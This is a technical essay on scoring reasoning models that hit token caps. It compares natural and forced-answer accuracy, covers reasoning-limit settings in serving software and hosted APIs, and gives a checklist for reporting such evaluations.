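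Qwen3-8B found the two families of solutions early and then spent most of its 8,192 tokens rechecking them. It had written out the sum and the result, 117, but ran out of tokens while stating its answer, so the text ends "answer is 11". The extractor found no answer, and the model got a zero for a problem it had solved. A forced answer would almost certainly have been 117.

A natural score can measure little more than whether the model finished. *Retrieved but not ranked* (Rashid and Kellis, 2026) tested whether a language model solves more competition problems when it sees a related problem with its solution. Without a related problem, the solver, DeepSeek-v4-flash, got 146 of 210 problems right (69.5%) with a cap of 32,768 tokens per problem. It also finished 146 responses, and 144 of those were correct. The other two correct answers came from unfinished responses that had stated the answer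 before the cap.

For 206 of the 210 problems, then, you can tell whether the response scored from whether it finished. The natural score gives little information about how far the solver had got on the 64 problems it didn't finish. Earlier increases in the cap had reduced the truncation rate from 80% to 50% and then to 31%, so the solver might have solved more problems with a still larger cap. The unfinished problems are presumably harder, though, so we can't assume it could solve nearly all of them.

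Under a tight token cap, a model's rank by natural score also depends partly on how briefly it writes. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of six models, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, at the approximate token caps in the column headings. Zeng and colleagues describe no forced answers in these runs.

| Model | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
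| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.9 | 58.6 | 73.8 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.6 | 42.8 | 60.2 | 77.3 | 88.0 |
| GLM-Air-106B | 2.4 | 28.3 | 49.6 | 71.7 | 86.1 |
| Hunyuan3-295B | 22.4 | 46.3 | 60.6 | 70.7 | 81.5 |
| Step-Flash-196B | 25.8 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 71.7 | 80.2 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 0.1 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 55.9 | 80.0 |

Step-Flash ranks first at 1,000 tokens and fifth at 32,000. Its 25-point lead over GLM-Air at 4,000 tokens becomes a 6-point deficit at 32,000. Qwen-3.6-Plus rises from almost nothing to 80.0%, level with Step-Flash. Even that score may be too low, because its AIME responses averaged 25,812 tokens at the largest cap and some probably reached the limit.

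### What a forced answer adds and what it takes away

Forced scores include some answers that the model never worked out. An evaluator can estimate the credit from blind guessing on multiple-choice tests, but models can make plausible guesses in free-response mathematics too. Zeng and colleagues print a second truncated trace, for an olympiad problem that asks for every function f on the rational numbers with f(x f(x) + y) = f(y) + x². The solutions are f(x) = x and f(x) = −x. Qwen3-8B was still substituting special values when it reached the cap and had no argument that led to a solution. But f(x) = x is an obvious first guess, so a forced answer might have included it and earned some credit.

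Forcing also takes the decision to stop away from the model. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, describe the effect with two probabilities at the same point in a trace. The commitment is the probability that the answer would be right if the model had to stop now. The verdict is the probability that its answer will be right if it continues to the end. The expected gain from stopping is the difference:

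gain from stopping = commitment − verdict

Two reasoning traces can each have a 50% chance of reaching the right answer if allowed to continue, while an answer forced now would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. Stopping would therefore raise accuracy on the first trace and lower it on the second. A forced score measures how accurate the model's answers are at the token cap, but an evaluator who wants to know what a model can solve is usually more interested in its accuracy when it has plenty of tokens.

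Zhou and colleagues used a planted error to show how much a forced answer can differ from the one a model gives when allowed to continue. They took 90 points in reasoning traces where a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had the right answer to a MATH-500 problem. At each point, they inserted a remark that the earlier work was mistaken and that the correct answer was some other number. When the software forced an answer right away, only 32.2% of the answers were right, and 64.4% repeated the planted number. When the model could continue, 93.6% of its final answers were right, compared with 94.4% without the remark.

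Ordinary traces contain false steps too, even without planted errors. In the pie-chart trace from Brown and colleagues' study, the forced answer went from 107 to 106 and back to 107. A cap that falls just after a false step makes the model look worse than it is.

Continuing to reason can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the same study, Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which the small DeepSeek model already had the right answer, then let it continue four times from each. On average, 3.6% of the continuations ended with a wrong answer. At 348 of the points, all four continuations ended with the right answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Because the model had the right answer at every starting point, the test could only detect harm from continuing, not cases in which more reasoning would have corrected a wrong answer.

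In a replay of stopping rules, Zhou and colleagues used the correct answers to stop each trace at its best checkpoint, which no real evaluator could do. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the small model, or two more problems across 110 test traces, and from 77.5% to 80.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model, or two more across 80. Better timing would therefore prevent few of these models' mistakes.

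### A capped baseline needs a forced answer

Researchers who train a model to reason more briefly often compare it with the original model under a smaller token cap. If the original can't answer when it reaches the cap, the difference in their scores reflects both the quality of the reasoning and the number of missing answers.

Brown and colleagues avoid this problem. To train their early-stopping model, they sampled 1,000 traces on 50 problems and read a short answer at up to 40 points in each trace. They labelled a point as settled if its answer and every later answer matched the last one. Training made the end-of-thinking marker more likely at settled points and less likely before them. A penalty kept the model's other predictions close to the original model's. A wrong answer that never changes also counts as settled, because the rest of the trace wouldn't have corrected it.

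The original model scored 87.70% with an average of 3,115 tokens when it was capped at 4,096 tokens and forced to answer. The trained version, with its cap still at 16,384, scored 94.73% with 2,904. A second version, trained to stop even earlier, scored 93.71% with 2,356 tokens, while the original scored 80.77% with 2,314 under a cap of 2,560. The trained model probably does better because it can save tokens on easy problems and spend them on hard ones, whereas a cap takes tokens only from the longest traces, which tend to be on the hardest problems. Missing answers can't explain the gaps, because every capped response got a forced answer.

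Zeng and colleagues make a similar comparison with the same original model and find a much larger gap. Qwen3-4B averaged 62.4% on four mathematics benchmarks with a cap of 8,192 tokens and 31.9% with a cap of 2,048. At the lower cap, 93.3% of its responses reached the limit. The two versions they trained to be brief scored 61.0% and 62.3%, averaging about 1,900 and 2,000 tokens. They conclude that training a model to be brief is not the same as cutting off its output.

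The conclusion may be right, but the 31.9% is a poor baseline. The paper describes the capped run as having "no re-prompting" and mentions no step that closes the trace, so the model probably had no chance to give a forced answer. The comparison also matches average length but not the token limit. The trained versions kept the cap of 8,192 tokens, so they could use four times as many tokens as the baseline on hard problems. Their AIME responses averaged 2,253 and 2,532 tokens, more than the baseline's cap allowed.

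The 31.9% is also not natural accuracy in the strict sense. Fewer than 7% of the responses finished, so at least 25 of the 32 points must have come from responses that hit the cap. The grader presumably accepted boxed answers from inside unfinished traces. Qwen3-4B sometimes writes a boxed answer before it closes its trace, as one trace in the paper shows.

Results from Brown and colleagues suggest that a fairer baseline, with forced answers, would have scored much higher. Qwen3-4B scored 59.0% on MATH-500 in Zeng and colleagues' capped run and 80.77% in Brown and colleagues' run, which forced answers at 2,560 tokens. The extra 512 tokens and the different graders explain some of the difference, but forcing probably explains much of it. Zeng and colleagues' trained versions scored 88.2% and 90.2%, so they would probably have kept a lead, but a far smaller one.

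Forced answers can also confirm that an accuracy gap is real. Brown and colleagues trained another version to imitate traces cut at the first settled answer. It used almost exactly as many tokens as their second early-stopping version, but its natural accuracy was 87.45%, compared with 93.61% for the early-stopping version. With forced answers, the accuracies were 87.53% and 93.71%. The gap stayed at about 6 points, so the imitating version was solving fewer problems, and unfinished answers explained almost none of the difference.

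### Selection among unfinished traces

Accuracy among unfinished traces often falls as the token limit rises. This doesn't by itself show that long reasoning makes answers worse, because the traces still unfinished at a high limit are a different group from those unfinished at a low one. Suppose a model is working on four problems at a low limit, and forced answers would be right on three of them. If two of those three traces finish under a higher limit, accuracy among the unfinished traces falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

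Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects with an identity. For an earlier limit T and a later limit T′:

change in accuracy among unfinished traces = change in the answers of traces still running at T′ + change in which traces are still running

One part is the change in the answers, calculated by comparing the same traces at both limits. The other part is the accuracy at T of the traces that will still be running at T′, minus the accuracy at T of all traces running at T. The measurements come from forcing an answer of up to 48 tokens every 512 tokens and adding up the changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The table shows the results for five models on MATH-500, in percentage points.

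| Model | Total change among unfinished traces | From changed answers | From which traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In all five models, the traces that kept running gained right answers. Accuracy among unfinished traces still fell in four of the models, because problems with right answers finished and left the group. When the budget rose from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, this accuracy fell by 28.6 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its traces that kept running gained 7.9 points, but the interval ran from −4.4 to +21.8, so it's unclear whether such long reasoning still helped. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters and were tested on mathematics.

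Forced accuracy on truncated responses depends on which questions the model leaves unfinished. In Carlon and colleagues' GPQA Diamond results for Qwen3-14B, forced answers were right on 44% of unfinished questions at 2,048 tokens and on 30% at 8,192. More than a hundred questions had left the unfinished group by the higher limit, so the extra tokens didn't necessarily make any answers worse. Two models' forced accuracies on their own truncated responses are therefore comparable only if the questions are the same.

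Accuracy on finished responses has the same problem in reverse. *ThinkBit* reports this measure for several compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B, in which every weight is a small integer multiplied by a scale factor. The three versions in the table differ in whether the last training stages adjusted the scale factors, the integers or both.

| Last training stages | Traces finished | Accuracy when finished | Overall accuracy |
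|---|---|---|---|
| Scale factors only | 88.0% | 53.9% | 47.5% |
| Scale factors, then integers | 69.6% | 61.7% | 43.0% |
| Integers, without the separate scale stage | 57.2% | 64.5% | 37.0% |

The version with the lowest overall score has the highest accuracy on the problems it finishes, probably in part because those are mostly easier problems. When forced to answer after 4,000 thinking tokens, the other two versions tie at 44.4%, but after 16,000 the scale-factor version leads by 45.2% to 39.2%. A forced score therefore describes a model at one token limit, and even the order of two models can depend on which limit the evaluator chose.

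The cause of an improvement can still be clear if we know both the share of traces a model finished and its accuracy on them. Further training on complete reasoning traces raised the 0.52 GB version's score from 46.7% to 73.0%. The share of traces it finished rose only from 86.0% to 87.1%, while its accuracy on finished traces rose from 54.2% to 83.8%. Selection can't explain a gain that large when the finishing rates are so similar, so the model had become better at solving the problems.

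### Truncation that differs between test conditions

A cap can distort an experiment on a single model if one condition makes its responses longer. Rashid and Kellis found this problem in a pilot for their study of worked examples. The solver hit its cap on 50% to 53% of problems when the prompt included extra material and on 38.6% when it didn't, so the extra material could have looked harmful even if it improved the reasoning. They discarded the pilot, in which accuracy with the correct related solution was 63.6% over all responses and 82.9% over complete ones.

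Scoring only complete answers wouldn't have fixed the comparison, because each condition would then have been scored on a different set of problems. In Rashid and Kellis's main experiment, truncation rates were nearly equal across conditions, between 30.5% and 31.4%. They also compared the three conditions on the 127 problems that the solver finished in all of them, where accuracy was between 97.6% and 100%, with or without help.

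That comparison uses the same problems throughout, but the solver had almost no room to improve on them. It doesn't show whether a worked example helps on the other 83. Forced answers would have given some evidence about those, but the comparison could still be uneven. If one condition leads to longer traces, a fixed limit interrupts them at an earlier stage of the work, so its forced answers come from less complete reasoning.

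Truncation is also easy to miss when the software always returns an answer. One model that Rashid and Kellis used to judge search results hit its token cap in 63.3% of 2,000 responses. The software still extracted a choice from each of these and recorded it as if the judge had reached a conclusion. They noticed only because they checked why each response had ended, and they excluded the whole condition.

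### Is knowing when to stop part of the capability?

The argument for natural scoring is that a model is of little use without a reserve if it never stops. The 0.78 GB version of Qwen3-1.7B had 32,000 tokens per problem, far more than most MATH-500 problems need, and still often gave no answer. Deciding that a result is good enough is part of solving a problem. In longer tasks, where nobody can tell in advance when to interrupt the model, failing to stop at the right time could be a serious weakness.

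The case for forced scoring is that a model's failure to stop on its own is weak evidence about the limits of its reasoning, because software can easily make it stop and a little training can teach it to stop sooner. An answer reserve takes a few lines of code. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to stop earlier using 50 problems and about 56 minutes on one GPU, which reduced its token use by 40% with little change in forced accuracy.

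Their measurements also suggest that stopping and solving are separate skills. The original model could solve about 95% of the problems, but the probability it gave to the end-of-thinking marker was almost no help in predicting whether its current answer was right and would stay right. They tested this by comparing pairs of points, one where the answer was right and would stay right and one where this wasn't true, and counting how often the first had the higher probability. With pairs taken at the same token count, this happened 50.7% of the time for the original model, about what chance would give, and 80.7% of the time for the trained version.

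Forced scores can also understate a model's ability, because they measure only what one particular procedure can get out of it. When Brown and colleagues trained a model without the penalty that kept it close to the original, it repeated closing markers or gave no final answer. Its natural accuracy was 0.03%, and forcing answers from unfinished responses raised it only to 1.59%. The same training with the penalty produced a model that scored above 93%. The model trained without the penalty may have kept much of its mathematical ability, but neither of its scores could show this.

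The appropriate score depends on the claim. Natural accuracy measures what a user would get from the model under that token cap without a reserve. Forced accuracy comes closer to measuring what the model had worked out by then, plus some lucky guesses. Neither measures what the model could do with more tokens, and forced accuracy can be far below that level. For example, Qwen3-4B's forced accuracy on MATH-500 was more than 14 points higher with a cap of 16,384 tokens than with one of 2,560.

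### When the answer itself is too long

In 2025, researchers disagreed over whether reasoning models had failed at puzzles because they couldn't reason well enough or because they ran out of tokens. In June, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models had to list every move. Accuracy was high for small puzzles but collapsed by about ten discs, which the paper presented as a limit on the models' reasoning.

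*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen's reply to the Apple study, listed the AI model Claude Opus as first author. It argued that the longer solutions didn't fit within the output limits and that some models wrote that they were cutting their lists short. When asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, the models could write one in a few thousand tokens. The reply also noted that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so a model that failed them had made no mistake.

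The arithmetic only partly supports the argument about output limits. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Two of the models had a 64,000-token limit. At roughly ten tokens per move, the answer takes up the following share of that limit.

| Discs | Moves | Approximate answer length in tokens | Left for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,600 | 61,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,200 | 53,800 |
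| 12 | 4,095 | 41,000 | 23,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 82,000 | none |
| 15 | 32,767 | 328,000 | none |

With 13 or more discs, a complete list of moves can't fit within the token limit, so failures there don't measure reasoning. At ten discs the list fits easily, unless the model also writes out the moves several times in its trace. The Apple study found that traces became shorter near the point of collapse, well below the limit. Running out of tokens can't explain that directly, although a model might give up early because it expects a very long answer. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke paper and acknowledged errors in it.

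Later work supported each side on a different puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. They still had trouble at around eight discs, which suggests that output limits weren't the whole cause. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs of travellers. The program test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, and writing it is a different task from carrying out a thousand moves without a mistake.

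An answer reserve couldn't have settled the dispute. A reserve has to be at least as long as the answer, which is impossible when the answer is longer than the whole token cap. When the answer only just fits, the reserve leaves almost no tokens for reasoning. In either case, the evaluator needs a larger cap, answers in several parts or a shorter form of answer. Asking for a program instead of a list shortens the answer, but it also changes which ability the test measures.

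### Ruling out dangerous capabilities

Underestimating a model matters most when an evaluator wants to show that it lacks a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack. In the system card for its o1 model (December 2024), OpenAI describes its evaluation results as a likely lower bound on what the model can do, and says that longer runs, better prompts, further training or different supporting software could bring out more. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, distinguishes in its 2024 guidelines on elicitation between real failures and spurious ones, which a modest amount of extra work could remove.

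Running out of tokens is usually a spurious failure, because someone who wants to misuse a model can pay for more. Counting it as a real failure can greatly underestimate what the model can do. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 54.4% on four mathematics benchmarks with a budget of about 2,000 tokens and 88.0% with about 8,000. On AIME 2025 alone, its score rose from 10.0% to 80.0%. Its average response grew only from 1,586 to 2,581 tokens, so most of the gain came from letting a minority of responses run longer. If these had been tests of a dangerous skill, an evaluator using the smaller budget could have declared a capable model safe.

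Forced answers reduce this error on tests with short answers, such as multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They do much less for tasks that require a long series of actions, because an interrupted attack or an unfinished program has no short answer to ask for. Even where forcing works, a model that correctly answers questions it could hardly have guessed under a tight token cap has the knowledge, but one that answers them incorrectly may only have needed more tokens.

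## Setting up and reporting an evaluation with a reserve

An evaluator who has a model's weights runs it with a serving program, which loads the model and answers requests. Several of these programs now have a built-in reasoning limit, so adding an answer reserve may take only a setting or two. Hosted models can be much harder to test this way because the provider runs the software and may hide the reasoning trace.

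### Reasoning limits in serving software

NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* describes how to limit thinking tokens in NIM, the company's packaged serving software. A request can include a maximum number of thinking tokens. NIM counts tokens from the start of the trace and forces a closing string at the maximum. By default the string is only the end-of-thinking marker, but the evaluator can add words after it, such as "Final answer:".

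The trace can run past the token limit. If the model hasn't reached a line break by then, NVIDIA by default allows 10% more tokens so that the model can finish its sentence. For its Nemotron Nano 2 model, NVIDIA used a different rule, which closed the trace at the next line break or after 500 extra tokens, whichever came first. With a limit of 512 tokens, the first rule allows up to 563 and the second up to 1,012.

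The total cap is a separate setting. One of NVIDIA's example requests allows 512 tokens in total and 128 for thinking, leaving a reserve within the cap. Even if the model uses the whole extension, 371 tokens remain for the closing string and the answer. The feature doesn't yet work with structured generation, which restricts the output to a set format. An evaluator therefore can't stop the trace and restrict the answer to the letters A to D in the same request.

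vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* describes a similar limit. Each request can set its own `thinking_token_budget`, and without one only the total cap applies. The closing string can include a sentence before the marker, such as "I have to give the solution based on the reasoning directly now." The evaluator sets this string when starting the server, so comparing two closing strings means starting it twice.

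A third program, llama.cpp, is popular for running compressed models on personal computers. Until March 2026, its reasoning budget could only switch thinking off. *Handle reasoning budget* (pwilkin, 2026) added a token limit and an optional message inserted just before the marker. An early test used Qwen3.5-9B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks.

| Setting | HumanEval accuracy |
|---|---|
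| Full reasoning | about 93% |
| No reasoning | about 88% |
| Limit of 400 or 1,000 tokens, with a message | about 89% |
| Limit, without a message | 79% |

The message was " ... reasoning budget exceeded, need to answer." Without it, the model solved about 15 fewer tasks than it did with no reasoning. According to Debian's *llama-server* manual of August 2026, the default is no message, so an evaluator who sets only the limit gets the bare marker. The figures come from an informal check during development and may not hold up exactly, but the gap is large enough to make the default a concern.

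Developers disagree about how much such a message can do. ggml-org's *Feature Request* (2026) objects that it arrives at the exact cutoff, when the model has no reasoning tokens left to act on it, and calls the result truncation with "a cosmetic suffix". The HumanEval test suggests that the message can do more than that, since the model still reads it when writing its answer. An earlier warning might work even better. The request proposes one, along with a separate budget for a conclusion, and cites Muennighoff and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, but neither group tested a warning before the cutoff. A third proposal is to make the marker gradually more likely as the budget runs low. In the discussion of the original change, pwilkin replied that people who had tried this found it made no difference until the software was effectively forcing the marker.

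An evaluator can fully control the closing text by using two calls. By default, llama-server continues from a partial response at the end of a request, so the evaluator can save the trace from the first call, add any text to it and request the rest in the second. According to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, SGLang, another serving program, accepts custom code that changes the model's token scores if the operator enables this when starting the server.

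A limit can also fail without warning. A user of vLLM 0.18.0 reported on the project's forum that Qwen3.5-9B, while extracting data from images of documents, reasoned in loops on dense pages until it ran out of tokens. The limit meant to stop it had no effect and produced no error. A bug in llama.cpp's server likewise discarded limits set in individual requests until the developers fixed it. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the split-budget run that exactly matched its baseline may have had a similar fault.

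A quick way to test the limit is to run a few questions with it set to about 50 tokens. Every trace should stop there, or within the extension, and the closing text should appear in every output. After the main run, the evaluator can check that the longest trace also stopped at the limit or within the extension.

### Hosted models

An evaluator using a hosted model needs to know whether the service accepts a reasoning limit, whether that limit is strict, what the service returns when the tokens run out, and whether a request can include closing text. These details can change between model versions. Anthropic's documentation, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, shows how much they have changed.

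Older Claude models accept a thinking budget, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes it as a target, not a strict cap. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* explains that Claude 4.7 and later models reject the setting. Users of these models instead choose an effort level, which Anthropic's *Thinking* calls soft guidance. The strict limit is `max_tokens`, which covers thinking and answer together. Anthropic's *Messages* reference also lists an optional task budget, which may be another control. Neither the effort level nor `max_tokens` reserves tokens for the answer.

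If a Claude model reaches the token cap, the response has the stop reason "max_tokens", and the answer is often incomplete or missing. A response that fills the context window has a different stop reason, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises users to treat it as truncated too. An evaluator can therefore calculate the truncation rate from the stop reasons, without seeing the reasoning.

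Evaluators can't force an answer in the same trace with Anthropic's models. Anthropic returns only an encrypted copy of the trace and, if the user asks for it, a summary by a different model. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject requests that supply the beginning of the answer, and earlier models reject them while thinking is on.

The evaluator can still send a second request, which can return the interrupted response unchanged, including its encrypted reasoning, and add a message asking for an immediate answer. Anthropic describes this method for responses that hit the cap soon after the model has used a tool, so an evaluator would need to check that it also works when the cap interrupts the reasoning. Newer Claude models keep reasoning from earlier turns in context, but several older ones discard it when a new user message arrives, so they start the question over.

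A second request differs from a forced answer even when the model can see its earlier reasoning. The model responds to a new user message instead of continuing its own text, and it may start reasoning again before it answers. Users can't turn off thinking in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, so the evaluator can only lower the effort and set a small cap, which the model may again use up before answering. If the model does reason further, the score no longer measures what it had worked out by the original limit.

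Sending the summary in place of the trace makes the score depend partly on the quality of the summary. The model that writes it may leave out a half-finished calculation or state a conclusion more clearly than the trace did.

OpenAI's models can also run out of tokens before any visible text appears, and their main control is likewise an effort level. The programmer Armin Ronacher pointed out in August 2026 that in gpt-oss this level is a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". The model learned in training to adjust how much it reasons in response to that line, and no software counts the tokens. A lower effort level therefore shortens the average trace but doesn't guarantee that any particular trace will end in time. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, a guide to the company's software for AI agents, says that the software raises the minimum output allowance for short internal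 jobs, such as writing a title, so that hidden reasoning can't use up all the tokens.

The no-reasoning baseline also depends on the service. According to Docker, OpenAI's older reasoning models always reason internally, while GPT-5.6 and later have a setting that switches reasoning off. Anthropic lets users switch reasoning off on Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that removes the thinking before the first output. For Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the closest substitute is the lowest effort level, and evaluators who use it should label the result as low-effort accuracy.

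### A disclosure worth copying

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, show how to report a comparison that a token cap has distorted. They trained small models to give better probabilities for their answers, so that a user can decide which answers to trust. For one experiment, in which the models ran in thinking mode, they decided in advance to set the cap at the smallest multiple of 256 tokens that let 90% of the untrained model's responses finish, up to a maximum of 2,048. None of the four combinations of model and task reached 90% within 2,048 tokens, so all of them got the maximum.

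When a trace reached the cap, the software closed it, added the marker "Answer:" and read the probabilities of the answer options. Traces reached the cap more often with the new training method than with the standard one. The rates below are for Qwen3-0.6B. GSM8K-Verify asks whether a proposed answer to a GSM8K problem is correct.

| Task | New method | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 41.9% | 35.5% |
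| GSM8K-Verify | 25.7% | 12.5% |

Gao and colleagues publish these rates and state that the comparison reflects both the quality of the probabilities and the rate of truncation. They treat the results as descriptive and list the forced markers among the study's limitations. On MMLU-Pro, their method kept its advantage even though more of its answers came from unfinished reasoning, which probably hurt its results. They don't rest their main claims on this, though they could have presented it as extra evidence for the method.

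Research papers vary a lot in how much they disclose. Althoubi gives a truncation rate for every model and benchmark, and Brown and colleagues give both natural and forced accuracy, but Su and colleagues don't describe how they forced answers.

### What to report

The following eight items would let a reader work out what a forced score means and compare it with others.

1. The token cap and the reserve, both in tokens, with any extension the software allows. Together they determine how much reasoning the model could do before it had to answer.
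2. Whether the reserve is inside the cap or on top of it. Otherwise a reader can't work out the total from the stated budget.
3. The exact closing text and the readout. In the llama.cpp test, adding one short message raised accuracy by about 10 points.
4. The truncation rate for each model and benchmark, plus the number of forced answers that ran out of tokens or that the grader couldn't read. Model families differ greatly in how long they reason. Marie (2026), in *Reasoning Budgets vs. Structured CoT*, notes that Gemma 4's traces often stay under 20,000 tokens, while those of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 can exceed 100,000. The same cap can therefore be generous for one model and tight for another.
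5. Natural and forced accuracy side by side, from the same grader. The difference is the part of the score that depends on the intervention, and it can change which model ranks first. If the reserve is inside the cap, natural accuracy should come from an ordinary run with the full cap, because the forced run interrupts some responses that would have finished.
6. Accuracy without reasoning, both on the whole benchmark and on the truncated questions. Without it, a reader can't tell how many forced answers the model would have got right from the question alone.
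7. All tokens used, including unfinished traces, second requests and any text the model had to process again. Some services give the number of reasoning tokens even when the trace is hidden. The sample usage record in Cloudflare's *GPT-5.4 mini* lists it separately.
8. A rerun with a larger cap, since a forced answer can't show what the model would have done with more room. The rerun should cover the whole benchmark. A model may finish a question on its second attempt by luck, so repeating only the truncated questions would make the larger cap look better than it is.

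A user's report in the llama.cpp discussion shows why the token count matters. A compressed version of Qwen3.5-27B got 3 of 30 AIME 2025 problems right with unlimited reasoning and 10 right with a limit of 1,000 tokens. The user credited the limit with stopping runaway reasoning. But the limited run took 89% as long as the unlimited one, so the model may have written nearly as many tokens, most of them after the marker. If so, much of the improvement came from reasoning that the limit didn't cover. The unlimited score is also suspiciously low for such a model, which suggests that some other limit was cutting responses off. Token counts and a truncation rate would have settled both questions.

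### A filled-in example

The settings and numbers in this example are invented. Two models answered every question ten times, with a total cap of 16,384 tokens per response. The software stopped any reasoning that reached 16,000 tokens and reserved the remaining 384 for the closing text and the answer. The closing text was "I have to answer now." followed by the end-of-thinking marker and "Final answer:". The models wrote their own answers, and the same grader scored finished and forced responses. Natural accuracy comes from an ordinary run with the full cap, in which no responses finished between 16,000 and 16,384 tokens.

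| | Model A, GPQA Diamond | Model B, GPQA Diamond | Model A, AIME 2025 | Model B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,980 | 1,980 | 300 | 300 |
| Truncation rate | 10.0% | 1.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| Forced answers cut off or unreadable | 4 of 198 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 90 | 1 of 15 |
| Natural accuracy | 70.0% | 73.0% | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| Forced accuracy | 75.0% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 69.0% |
| Forced accuracy, truncated responses only | 50% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
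| Accuracy without reasoning | 48% | 46% | 12% | 11% |
| Accuracy without reasoning, truncated questions only | 40% | 40% | 2% | 0% |
| Average output tokens, forced run | 7,900 | 4,100 | 11,800 | 8,600 |
| Natural accuracy with a cap of 65,536 | 78.0% | 74.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, forcing adds 5 points to model A's score and moves it ahead of model B. Direct answers to the questions where model A ran out of tokens would have added 4 points, so the unfinished reasoning accounts for only 1 of the 5. On AIME, forcing reduces model B's lead from 8 points to 6, but with the larger cap model A leads by 10. A reader who saw only the forced AIME scores would pick model B for hard mathematics, even when the token limit is high.
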